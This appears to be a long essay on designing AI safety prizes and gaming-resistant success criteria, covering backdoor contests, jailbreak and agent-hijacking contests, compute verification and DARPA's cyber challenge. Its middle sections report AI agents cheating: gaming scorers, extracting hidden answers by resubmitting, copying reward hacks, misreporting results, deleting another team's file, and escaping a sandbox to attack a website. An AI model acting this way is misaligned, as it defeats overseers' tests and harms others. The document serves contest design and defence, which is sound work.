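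A contest announced in July 2026 fixed some of these problems. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* offers seven models. One has a live trigger that entrants must find, five are decoys, and one demonstrates the mechanism. The winning sentence visibly sets off the backdoor, so entrants can check their own answers. The organisers also committed to their answer before the launch. In such a scheme, organisers publish a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the answer but wouldn't match if they changed it.

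Those organisers report that every published backdoor scanner they could run on their language models missed the live trigger, and that a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. But Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) report that their scanner recovered working triggers across a broad range of models and several kinds of backdoor. Both reports can be true, because a scanner's success depends heavily on who planted the backdoor and how. So a funder who wants a generally useful scanner should have several independent groups plant the backdoors.

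### Scores on a hidden test set

A contest with a single hidden fault gives each entrant one chance to be right. A test set of several hundred cases allows finer comparisons between entrants and suits tools that people will use repeatedly, such as a monitor that watches AI agents for sabotage. The organisers have to keep the cases secret, because a model trained on the answers can score well without having learned anything useful.

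Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, tried to guarantee this in a contest for AI systems that fix software problems. *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (Konwinski, 2025) explains that the organisers started collecting the test problems only after 616 teams had entered and submissions had closed, so nobody could have trained on them. The best entry solved 7.5% of the problems, while the best systems at the time scored around 75% on a popular public test of the same skill. Limits on computing power account for some of that gap, so it doesn't show the effect of leaked answers alone. The models of 2026 are far more capable, but collecting test problems after submissions close is still a good precaution.

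The size of the test set limits what a good score can show. If a monitor catches all *n* hidden cases of sabotage, its true miss rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That bound is 1% for 300 cases and 0.1% for 3,000. It holds only if future sabotage resembles the test cases. A model that sabotages its work may look for methods that the monitor misses, and no number of test cases devised by the organisers can rule that out.

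A score also has to penalize false alarms. If an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, someone has to review 100 false alarms a day. Similarly, IEEE SaTML's *Anti-BAD Challenge* (2025) requires entrants to remove the effects of backdoors from language models while keeping the models useful, so entrants can't win by making a model refuse everything.

Scoring an entry can cost almost nothing if it is a list of answers, but it costs more if organisers have to run the entrant's code. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, an account of a machine-learning contest, describes how the company reproduced every record-setting entry itself. AI coding agents made it easier to take part but harder to review entries and assign credit. A safety funder should budget for at least one full rerun of each entry that might win.

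### Surviving paid attacks

Paying people to attack a safeguard tests it more realistically than using a fixed set of hidden test cases, because human attackers see how the system responds and change their approach.

Anthropic ran two such tests, in late 2024 and early 2025, on a safeguard that screens users' questions to Claude and its answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes the first. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that got the guarded model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Over about two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical to deploy.

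Anthropic then built a version that refused far fewer harmless requests and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. The test had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. Four passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in total.

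Anthropic had a language model automatically grade whether each answer gave away enough, which is the only practical way to judge hundreds of thousands of conversations. Human experts can then concentrate on the few that might win money. The two results also show why "nobody broke it" is weak evidence. The first safeguard held for two months, but a larger group broke its more usable successor within a week. Because both the system and the group changed, nobody can tell which change led to the different result.

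Contests have since moved from chatbots to agents. On 20 October 2026 the security company Gray Swan relaunched its Arena, a website where people win money for getting AI models to break their rules. The new contest pays for hijacking an agent through content it comes across while working, such as a web page. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported a prize fund of $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The company's first contest, in September 2024, offered $40,000, according to an announcement by Dziemian. Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until 2 November.

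Success is in some ways easier to define for agents than for chatbots. A chatbot's answer can be partly harmful, but a log of an agent's actions can show whether it sent a confidential file in a simulated office. However, the organiser has to build that office. Gray Swan creates realistic environments, hires outsiders to test whether an agent could escape from them, and monitors the agents during the contest. It also requires a human to supervise every AI agent that takes part, and bars anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves.

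A shortage of skilled attackers may become a bigger problem than the cost of judging their attacks, because even weak safeguards can look strong when few good attackers test them. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work, because attacking an agent requires more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. Keeping the community of about 15,000 people together has taken a lot of effort.

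A funder who wants to reward a safeguard for withstanding attacks should therefore pay the attackers as well. If it offers $200,000 to the team whose safeguard holds out longest, it could set aside another $100,000 for successful attacks and publish how many skilled people took part and for how many hours. The funder also needs to limit how often a safeguard can refuse harmless requests, as Anthropic's prototype shows. Even then, the winning safeguard will have survived only what those people could do for that money, and a hostile government can spend more.

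### Devices that show what a data centre is computing

Countries or companies might agree to limit the development of advanced AI, for example by pausing new training runs. Each would need to know whether the others were complying, but none would want inspectors to read its customers' data or copy its models. A device that showed what a data centre was doing without revealing the data or models would solve much of this problem.

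This is one of the few areas where a funder can describe the desired product in detail. Delaney thinks it is probably the most promising category for AI safety prizes. Interest has grown in 2026. amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July to support tools for pacing the development of automated AI research.

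One possible product would let a data centre run finished models, which is called inference, but prevent it from training new ones. The centre could keep serving its users while an agreement was in force. Delaney credits the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, with the idea of converting existing data centres this way. A funder could offer a prize for a working prototype that meets targets for cost and quality, or promise to buy a set number of devices.

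A June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, describes a more general system. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, divides the work between recording evidence and examining it later:

1. Simple devices called network taps copy the data that passes between the servers.
2. The taps turn each record into a digital fingerprint. The outside inspectors receive only the fingerprints, and the data centre keeps the records.
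3. Later, the inspectors pick some fingerprints at random and demand the matching records.
4. The data centre feeds those records into a sealed set of computers, which check the fingerprints and run the same computations again.
5. The sealed computers release only an answer that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether the work used an approved model.

Checking a random sample of records costs less than checking all of them. If a fraction *f* of the records break the rules and inspectors examine *n* records at random, their chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When one record in a thousand breaks the rules, 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. A country that needs to keep its cheating secret must escape detection every time, so even occasional checks can deter it if the penalty is large enough.

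Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to deploy. A prize specification could use those figures and add a minimum detection rate and a maximum number of false alarms. False alarms matter because a stray hardware error can make a fingerprint fail to match, and a treaty wouldn't last long if one side treated every such error as cheating.

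Other sources agree that such hardware is feasible. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin School, concludes that checking AI development in data centres appears possible within a few years, with serious effort. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* specifies a gateway that blocks hidden channels in a data centre's traffic, and estimates that developing a demonstration device would take a small team of engineers roughly a few months. A prize of a few million dollars could cover that many times over. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that outsiders can verify, now or soon, the amount of computing power, its location and its division between training and inference.

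Testing a device costs much more than checking an answer. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that re-runs computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 processors. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the monitoring equipment. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. This arrangement is a good model for a prize's judges. Both descriptions come from Amodo's own article, so they show what the builders are attempting but not how well the systems work.

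A device that passes has worked in one installation against one team of attackers. Cankaya warns that a determined state could secretly rehearse its attacks on copies of the equipment. The system also relies on guards and cameras to control who enters the building, and it can't detect an undeclared data centre. Inference-only centres leave another gap, because the text their models generate can be used as training data elsewhere. Even if the system works perfectly, it only shows outsiders that a data centre is following the rules, so the rules themselves still have to make AI safer.

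### Will the money go to the wrong problems?

An output's place on the ladder depends on how the funder tests it. For an audit tool, the funder might use one planted fault, a large hidden test set or a panel of judges. The table gives the most demanding practical check for each of eleven outputs.

| Safety output | Way to check it | Main cost of checking | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
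| Proof that software in a data centre can't leak data | Proof checker | Agreeing on the theorem | Hardware flaws and human thieves |
| Proof that a small control network never gives a forbidden command | Proof checker | Defining inputs and commands exactly | Faulty sensors and larger models |
| Trigger for a backdoor | Planted answer | Building the altered models | Faults that nobody planted |
| Method for finding malicious circuits | Planted answer | Building varied examples and decoys | Subtler changes by better attackers |
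| Method for removing backdoors | Hidden test set | Rerunning entries on fresh models | Other kinds of backdoor |
| Monitor that catches sabotage by AI agents | Hidden test set | Writing realistic cases | Sabotage designed to avoid the monitor |
| Safeguard against jailbreaks | Paid attack | Recruiting skilled attackers | Better-funded or later attackers |
| Agent that resists hijacking | Paid attack | Building a safe simulated workplace | Workplaces unlike the simulation |
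| Device that limits a data centre to inference | Physical test | Equipment and an independent attack team | Undeclared data centres |
| Essay on how oversight of AI might fail | Expert judgement | Experts' time | Whether the experts are right |
| Proposal for an AI law | Expert judgement | Experts' time | Whether it would work in practice |

Organizers can check tools that find and fix software flaws by planting known flaws for the tools to find and testing whether the fixes work. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge shows how to run such a contest at scale.

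Prizes could draw money and talent towards the top of the table and away from the hardest questions about AI, which are at the bottom. Economic theory supports this concern. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others, and the employer may do better to pay a fixed wage. This suggests that a large prize for backdoor detection could leave fewer people thinking about why a model might deceive anyone.

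But the theory assumes that the same people do both kinds of work, and the contests so far have drawn in many outsiders. Kruger had a full-time job unrelated to AI research, saladino93 trained as an astrophysicist, and the best attacker in Gray Swan's original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. These are only three people, but none seems to have left conceptual safety research to compete for a prize. The sums have also been small. The Jane Street and October Gray Swan prizes total $350,000, about 0.25% of the $140 million in technical safety grants that Coefficient Giving's team investigated in 2025. A billion-dollar prize programme would be much more likely to draw established researchers away from other work.

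An output that is easy to check can also be important, so ease of checking is not a reason for a funder to reject it. Verification hardware, for example, can be specified and its performance measured on a test bench, and many proposed international agreements would need it.

A more immediate danger is that a contest rewards a convenient substitute for what matters. While looking for Jane Street's first trigger, tushard noticed that an innocuous line giving the year or time could make the model write a less secure login function, one that compared passwords in plain text. Some small changes to the line removed the effect. This was not the planted backdoor, and it may have been ordinary sensitivity to wording. But someone auditing a coding model would want to know about it, and the contest's answer key included only a strange but harmless reaction to a Game of Life board.

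A funder can reserve part of the prize for real faults that the organisers didn't plant, and let judges decide which deserve it. Before launching the prize, the funder can also ask the companies that would use a winning tool what they would do differently if a tool met the prize criterion. If they wouldn't delay a release, change a safeguard or inspect a model because of the result, the criterion is probably measuring the wrong thing.

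The price of solving a well-specified problem should fall as AI research gets cheaper, because agents do best where they can score their own progress, as they did in Anthropic's $18,000 trial. A funder who keeps offering the same prizes will overpay for those results and leave too little money for work that still depends on scarce human judgement. It would do better to set a separate budget for that work before announcing any prize, and to move money into it as the checkable problems get cheaper to solve.

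## Writing a success criterion that resists gaming

Once a funder has chosen a checkable output, it has to write down what counts as a pass. Entrants will work towards the written test, and some will find ways to pass it without producing what the funder wanted.

Suppose a funder wants a tool that finds hidden behaviours in language models. The funder takes 20 copies of a public model and tosses a coin for each. If the coin lands heads, the funder trains that copy to do something odd in rare circumstances, such as praising one company whenever a prompt mentions a wedding. The funder then offers $200,000 to the first entrant who correctly classifies at least 18 of the 20 copies as altered or unaltered. The rule is short and a program can apply it, but it has several loopholes.

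### Why a target drifts from its purpose

Holmström and Milgrom's theory about workers with several tasks also applies within a single project. Their example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills in the test. In 1989, one teacher in South Carolina gave her geography classes answers to the statewide test to improve her own rating.

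An entrant for the 20-model prize also has two tasks, sorting these 20 models and building a method that works on other models, but the prize pays only for the first. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that the harder the other task is to measure, the weaker the reward for the measured one should be. A $200,000 prize is a strong reward, so the funder has to make the test measure as much of the second task as it can.

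Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistic becomes less reliable once people try to control it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) builds on Garrabrant's prize-winning essay and describes four ways this happens.

Regressional Goodhart arises because an entry's score is its true quality plus some noise, and picking the highest score therefore also favors good luck. If quality and noise vary equally among entrants and both follow a bell curve, the winner's real lead over the average is half its measured lead. With 1,000 entries instead of 10, the winner is about twice as far above average in quality, but its score also overstates that quality by about twice as much. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure, though a longer test reduces the noise.

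Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary scores no longer holds at very high ones. A detector that a researcher tunes lightly on 20 small models may work on others too. If the researcher spends thousands of hours removing its last errors, the detector may come to depend on quirks of those 20 models.

Causal Goodhart comes from changing something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so an automatic grader may learn to favour long answers, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.

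In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals deliberately exploits the measure. The usual story is that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them. A bounty for backdoors in public models would carry the same risk, because an entrant could plant a backdoor, publish the model and collect the money for finding it.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage depends partly on the tail of the score's errors, meaning how common very large errors are. When they are common enough, pushing the score higher can do nothing for the real goal or even harm it. Gaming produces such errors, as when a worthless tool scores 20 out of 20 because it has stolen the answers.

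### How often AI agents cheat

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left adversarial gaming out of its experiments because the models were too weak to attempt it. Current agents attempt it often enough that companies publish rankings. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes a case in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

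| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

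The figures are rough, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The rate also depends heavily on the tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on a different set of tempting tasks. The worst behaviour is rarer in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions.

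Even a low rate of cheating is a problem for a prize, because the highest score wins. Suppose 100 agents enter and four of them cheat. If cheating gives a perfect score and honest work rarely does, one of the four will probably win.

Forbidding cheating reduces it, but not enough. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs. A list of banned behaviours and a threat of automatic failure cut that to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning. The cheating also changed, with fewer web searches for published solutions and more probing of the test's infrastructure.

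Cheating also spreads from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which agents wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests, one of which was faulty. A correct program would fail the faulty test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. Most of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Of those that could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

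Rejecting a cheat didn't reliably stop agents who saw it from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents who saw one went on to cheat. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Results varied a lot between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Many contests show entries and scores on a public leaderboard while still open. If organisers post winning code before auditing it, they recreate the conditions under which nearly all of Vaid's agents cheated, and removing the entry later may not help much. Organisers should keep entries private until somebody has checked them, and should announce faults in the test promptly. Admitting that the test was faulty cut copying from 86% to 44% for one older model, though only from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna.

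### What agents did to a safety score

Anthropic's trial, in which nine Claude agents far outscored two human researchers, is the best evidence of how agents treat a numerical target in alignment research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes how the agents gamed that target. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weak model's judgements, and they never saw the correct answers. But they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked, and it returned a score each time.

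On mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak model and chose that answer. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, and also worked out which AI model had written each program and which of those models made more mistakes. Some agents trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the run that happened to score best. Others extracted answers from the server by changing one prediction, resubmitting and seeing whether the score went up.

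Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the test difficult to game, but none of them predicted these tricks. When they blocked them, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours, because under looser limits the agents rationed their attempts. Anthropic detected and disqualified the gamed entries, but it had designed the task and could inspect everything the agents did. A prize organiser who receives only a finished tool has much less information for detecting gaming.

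### Where to set the pass mark

The funder has to rule out lucky guessers before dealing with clever cheats. With even odds for each model, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely sets of answers. Of these, 190 + 20 + 1 = 211 get at least 18 of the 20 right, so a guesser succeeds about once in 5,000 tries. The next table compares that guesser with a useful tool that is right about each model 90% of the time.

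| Pass mark out of 20 | Guesser's chance | Useful tool's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 in 169 | 96% |
| 17 | 1 in 776 | 87% |
| 18 | 1 in 4,970 | 68% |
| 19 | 1 in 49,932 | 39% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 12% |

None of the pass marks in the table works very well. With a pass mark of 18, a third of useful tools would fail, and if a thousand people guessed independently, there would be an 18% chance that at least one of them passed. A bigger test solves both problems. With 100 models and a pass mark of 80, the useful tool would pass more than 99% of the time, and a guesser would pass less than once in a billion attempts.

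Training 100 models costs more, so the funder may prefer to keep 20 and also require entrants to name the planted behaviour. Suppose the organisers draw each behaviour from a list of 50. An entrant can still pass by guessing, because they can answer "clean" for all 20 models and never name anything. They pass if the coin tosses leave at least 18 models clean, and the chance of that is 211 in 1,048,576, the same as before.

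The funder can close this loophole by planting behaviours in exactly ten models. To get 18 right, an entrant must then correctly name the behaviour in at least eight of them. Someone who knew which ten models had planted behaviours, but had to guess what the behaviours were, would succeed about once in 900 billion tries. Fixing the number without requiring names would be a mistake, because a guesser who knew the number would pass about once in 1,800 tries.

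An entrant's claim to have identified a planted behaviour needs a separate test, because entrants in Jane Street's puzzle sincerely described behaviours that nobody had planted. The funder can require entrants to submit prompts that trigger the behaviour in the altered model but not in the original.

### Keeping the answers out of reach

The simplest protection is a hidden test set, but every score that organisers return reveals something about the answers. In the 20-model contest, an entrant could first answer "clean" for every model and then change one answer at a time. Each rise or fall in the score shows whether that model is planted. After 21 submissions, the entrant knows all 20 answers without examining any of the models. Organisers should therefore give feedback on a separate practice set and score entries on the hidden set only once, at the end.

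The answers also have to be kept where agents can't reach them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

The organisers of the Konwinski Prize built its test set from problems that people reported on the code-sharing site GitHub after the deadline of 12 March 2025, according to *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results*. The main advantage of building the test set this late is that entrants couldn't steal the answers beforehand, because the answers didn't exist yet. The entrants' systems ran offline, so they couldn't look anything up.

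The prize also combined an absolute target with a relative one. Konwinski promised $1 million to the first open-source system to score above 90%. Nobody came close in the first round, but Eduardo Rocha de Andrade still received $50,000 for the best entry, as dig.watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* reported. The funder paid 5% of the main prize and learned how far off the target was.

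Waiting for new data takes time, so Konwinski planned to announce winners three months after the deadline. Entrants might also influence the data, since anybody can report a problem on GitHub, including one that their own system solves easily. DrivenData, which runs machine-learning contests, held one to identify which laboratory had designed a piece of DNA. It scored the entries on existing data and then, as an additional check, tested them on data collected after the contest had ended.

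In the 20-model contest, the organisers can collect the tools before training the test models, then run each tool themselves. The clean models should receive as much extra training as the planted ones, but of a harmless kind. Otherwise a tool could win just by detecting that someone had altered a model, much as Anthropic's agents guessed which programs worked from who had written them.

### Making false alarms expensive

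A tool that is right 90% of the time would probably win the prize, but most of its alarms could be false in practice because most models have no planted behaviour. Suppose one in 100 does, and an auditor runs the tool on 1,000 models. It correctly flags nine of the ten faulty models and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 clean ones, so eleven out of every twelve alarms are false.

The funder can discourage this by giving one point for each correct alarm and taking away *k* points for each false one. If the entrant's tool puts the chance of a planted behaviour at *q*, raising an alarm is worth

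*q* − *k*(1 − *q*)

points on average, which is positive only when *q* is above *k*/(*k* + 1). With *k* = 9, it makes sense to flag a model only when the tool is more than 90% sure. A guesser who flags models at random loses four points per alarm on average.

The penalty works only if the test contains enough clean models. A tool that raises no false alarms on ten clean models could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Clean models are easier to add than the others because nobody has to design a hidden behaviour for them or confirm that it works.

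### Getting a second team to repeat the result

Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to someone else. A prize can use the same division. The entrant competes for the $200,000. The funder pays a second team a flat fee to test whether the tool works elsewhere, so that team has no financial stake in the result.

The funder should plant its own behaviours in a different family of models and run the tool as the entrant wrote it. When Wen and colleagues moved their agents' methods from chat to new subjects, they sensibly allowed changes to settings but not to the method. A funder who had looked only at the original chat test would have thought the top two methods excellent. On a scale where 1 means recovering the whole gap, the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics but 0.47 in coding, and the second-best scored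 0.75 in mathematics and made coding performance worse.

New data from a similar source may not be enough to prevent gaming. Some of the agents' shortcuts in mathematics and coding also worked on test questions that Wen and colleagues had deliberately made different from the training questions. A different kind of measurement gives better protection. In its August follow-up, Anthropic also ran the audit tool Petri on a model trained with the agents' best method, and the model was still safer by that measure.

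The funder could pay $100,000 when the tool passes and the other $100,000 when the second team succeeds. Delaying half the money is hard on small teams, so the rules should set a deadline for the repeat test and require full payment if the organisers miss it.

### Letting judges refuse an entry

Organisers can't list every trick in advance, so they need the power to refuse an entry that passes the test but defeats its purpose. Prizes for proofs need this safeguard too. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that an agent found it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true by redefining a theorem's symbols.

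Letting judges refuse a winner makes the prize less attractive to honest entrants. If they think there is a 20% chance that the judges will refuse an honest winner, winning a $200,000 prize has an expected value of only $160,000. The power to refuse should therefore be narrow. For example, judges could refuse a tool only if it relies on something that would be absent outside the contest, such as a leaked answer or a trace of how the organisers made the models. They should publish their reasons and let the entrant appeal to somebody the funder doesn't employ.

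To apply the clause fairly, judges need to see how an entrant got the result, so the rules can require entrants to hand over their agents' full logs. Nobody could read all of them, but CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, uses language models to search agents' transcripts for cheating, and describes how in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. Judges should also compare the code with the log, because peralice caught Fable 5.2 reporting numbers slightly different from the ones its code used.

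The wording of the clause may also affect how agents behave. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 did. Vaid ran the comparison on one model, but sponsors can easily write that passing the test is necessary and that judges will then examine the method.

### Trying to break the test before launch

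Wen and colleagues did not foresee any of their agents' tricks, which is a good reason to test the rules before the prize opens. The funder can give agents the draft rules and sample models and see what they submit. A trial as large as Anthropic's would cost about $18,000, or 9% of the $200,000 prize, and might prevent the whole prize from going to a cheat.

In one useful rehearsal, the organisers give the agents 20 clean models and label ten of them "planted" at random. No honest method can do better than chance, so a tool that repeatedly does is exploiting a leak in the scoring. This rehearsal won't reveal traces that only real planting leaves, so the organisers also need one with planted models.

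Organisers who rehearse a contest with AI agents should include agents that cheat often. Gemini 3.8 Flash, with a cheating rate of 62.8%, may be a better tester than GPT-6.2 Astra. Organisers should also present the rehearsal as a real contest. On one task where Fable 5.2 often cheated, peralice added a line to the prompt explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. A rehearsal that is labelled as a test could therefore miss tricks that agents will use once money is involved.

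### Paying for the test itself

A funder who can't write a good criterion can offer a prize for one. SafeBench, a competition run by the Center for AI Safety, awarded prizes for new benchmarks, or standard tests, of AI risks. According to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, it drew nearly 100 entries and awarded $250,000, with $50,000 going to each of three winners and $20,000 to each of five others. Judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easy it was to score.

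Cybench, one of the top winners, contains 40 professional-level hacking tasks. The British and American government institutes and Anthropic had already used it, which is better evidence of its value than a judge's score. Anthropic later called the benchmark saturated because Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly every task, although Kouremetis points out that Anthropic reported no audit for cheating.

Another winner, Poser, resembles the 20-model example. It consists of 324 pairs of models. In each pair, one model is consistently aligned and the other is deceptively misaligned, and the task is to use their internal activity to tell which is which. Because the models are public, entrants can tune a tool on them, so a funder could use Poser for practice and train new models for the final.

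The earlier Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks on which bigger language models did worse, the reverse of the usual pattern. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes prizes of up to $100,000, with a maximum total of $250,000. Entrants submitted a set of test questions, results from several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, and an argument for why the task mattered. Requiring the argument made it harder to win with a trick question that had no practical importance. After the first of two rounds, entrants received reviews and results from other models, which they could use to improve their entries for the second.

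Many of the findings changed when researchers tried larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on many tasks performance fell as models grew and then rose again. Performance on four tasks still fell steadily under the standard test, though different prompting could change the pattern. Even where performance recovered, the largest model often did no better than the smallest, and the best model often scored close to chance.

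The entrants had met the criterion honestly, so the funder had no reason to ask for money back. But a claim about what happens as models grow is partly a prediction about models that don't exist yet, so a funder could pay half the prize for the pattern in current models and the rest if it persists in the next generation. This would also discourage entrants from searching hundreds of tasks for one where performance drops by chance.

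## A worked precedent: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, is the fullest example so far of paying for results that autonomous systems produce. Entrants built systems that had to find and fix security flaws in software without human help. The organisers planted most of the flaws, kept them secret until the contest and penalised false claims. DARPA (2025) put total prizes at more than $29 million. ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, committed $20 million to the prizes and to getting the technology into use.

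*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the best account of why some teams did better than others in the final. It analyses the finalists' code and the organisers' records. The researchers weren't neutral, since one of them, Taesoo Kim, led the winning team and others worked for a company that helped run the contest.

### What the systems had to do

The contest used open-source software, which hospitals, power plants and banks depend on. In each challenge in the final, a system received the code of a real C or Java project, such as the network tool Wireshark. In some challenges it had to look for flaws anywhere in the project, and in others only for flaws that a recent change had introduced. The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, taking ideas from old ones, so that an AI model couldn't recall the answer from its training data. Eight of the 48 scored challenges had no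 planted flaw. Systems could also earn points for flaws that nobody had planted.

A system proved that it had found a flaw by submitting an input that made the program crash. The organisers fed the input to the program through a harness, a small piece of test code, to confirm the crash. A patch, a change to the code to remove the flaw, earned points only if it stopped the crash without breaking the software's other functions. Systems also judged whether each of 13 bug reports was true (five were false), and could earn more points by matching crashes, patches and reports that concerned the same flaw.

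The final lasted about 143 hours. The teams could not access their systems during that time, so nobody could restart one that had stopped working.

### The scoring rule

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) set the points below. These points lost value steadily until the deadline, which was 12 hours after the start for a whole project and six hours for a recent change.

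| Submission | Points at the start | Points at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Input that crashes the program | 2 | 1 |
| Patch that removes the flaw | 6 | 3 |
| Correct verdict on a bug report | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correct link between a crash, a patch and a report | Up to 7 | Up to 5 |

A system that immediately found a flaw, patched it and linked the patch to the flaw earned 12 points: 2 for finding the flaw, 6 for the patch and 4 for the link. DARPA wanted tools that would help the people who maintain open-source projects, many of whom already receive more bug reports than they can handle. Systems lost points for incorrect links, because these would waste maintainers' time.

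DARPA then multiplied each challenge's points by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate. A team with 90% accuracy lost almost none of its points, a team with 50% lost 6%, and a team with 40% lost 13%. A second crash submitted for the same flaw didn't count as an error, but a redundant patch did.

This penalty was too weak to discourage the occasional guess. Suppose a team has earned 12 points from three correct submissions and is considering submitting a doubtful patch for a second flaw just before the deadline. A wrong patch would lower the team's accuracy to 75% and its score by about 0.05 points, while a correct one would add three points, so the guess is worth making if it has more than about a 1.5% chance of being right. The penalty becomes severe for a team that keeps guessing, and the same team would lose almost a third of its points if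 it submitted nine wrong patches.

In the semifinal, the organisers tested each patch only against a crash that the same team had found. In the final, they pooled the crashing inputs from all the teams, added their own, and required a patch to withstand every input that triggered the flaw. A patch that blocked one input but left the underlying mistake in place would fail if any rival had found another way to trigger it. The entrants therefore improved the test by submitting crashing inputs, at no extra cost to DARPA.

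DARPA also banned several tricks that an automatic test might miss. One was to fix a "double free", in which a program releases the same piece of memory twice, by deleting every instruction to release memory. The program would then use more and more memory. DARPA forbade teams to look for signs of the organisers' coding style, which would have revealed where the planted flaws were. The organisers reserved the right to audit entries for violations of the contest's "underlying ethos" as well as its written rules.

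### Stages, prizes and credits

| Stage | Who could win | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Track, opened in 2023 | Up to seven small companies | $1 million each |
| Semifinal, August 2024 | The top seven of 42 teams | $2 million each |
| Final, August 2025 | First, second and third | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million |

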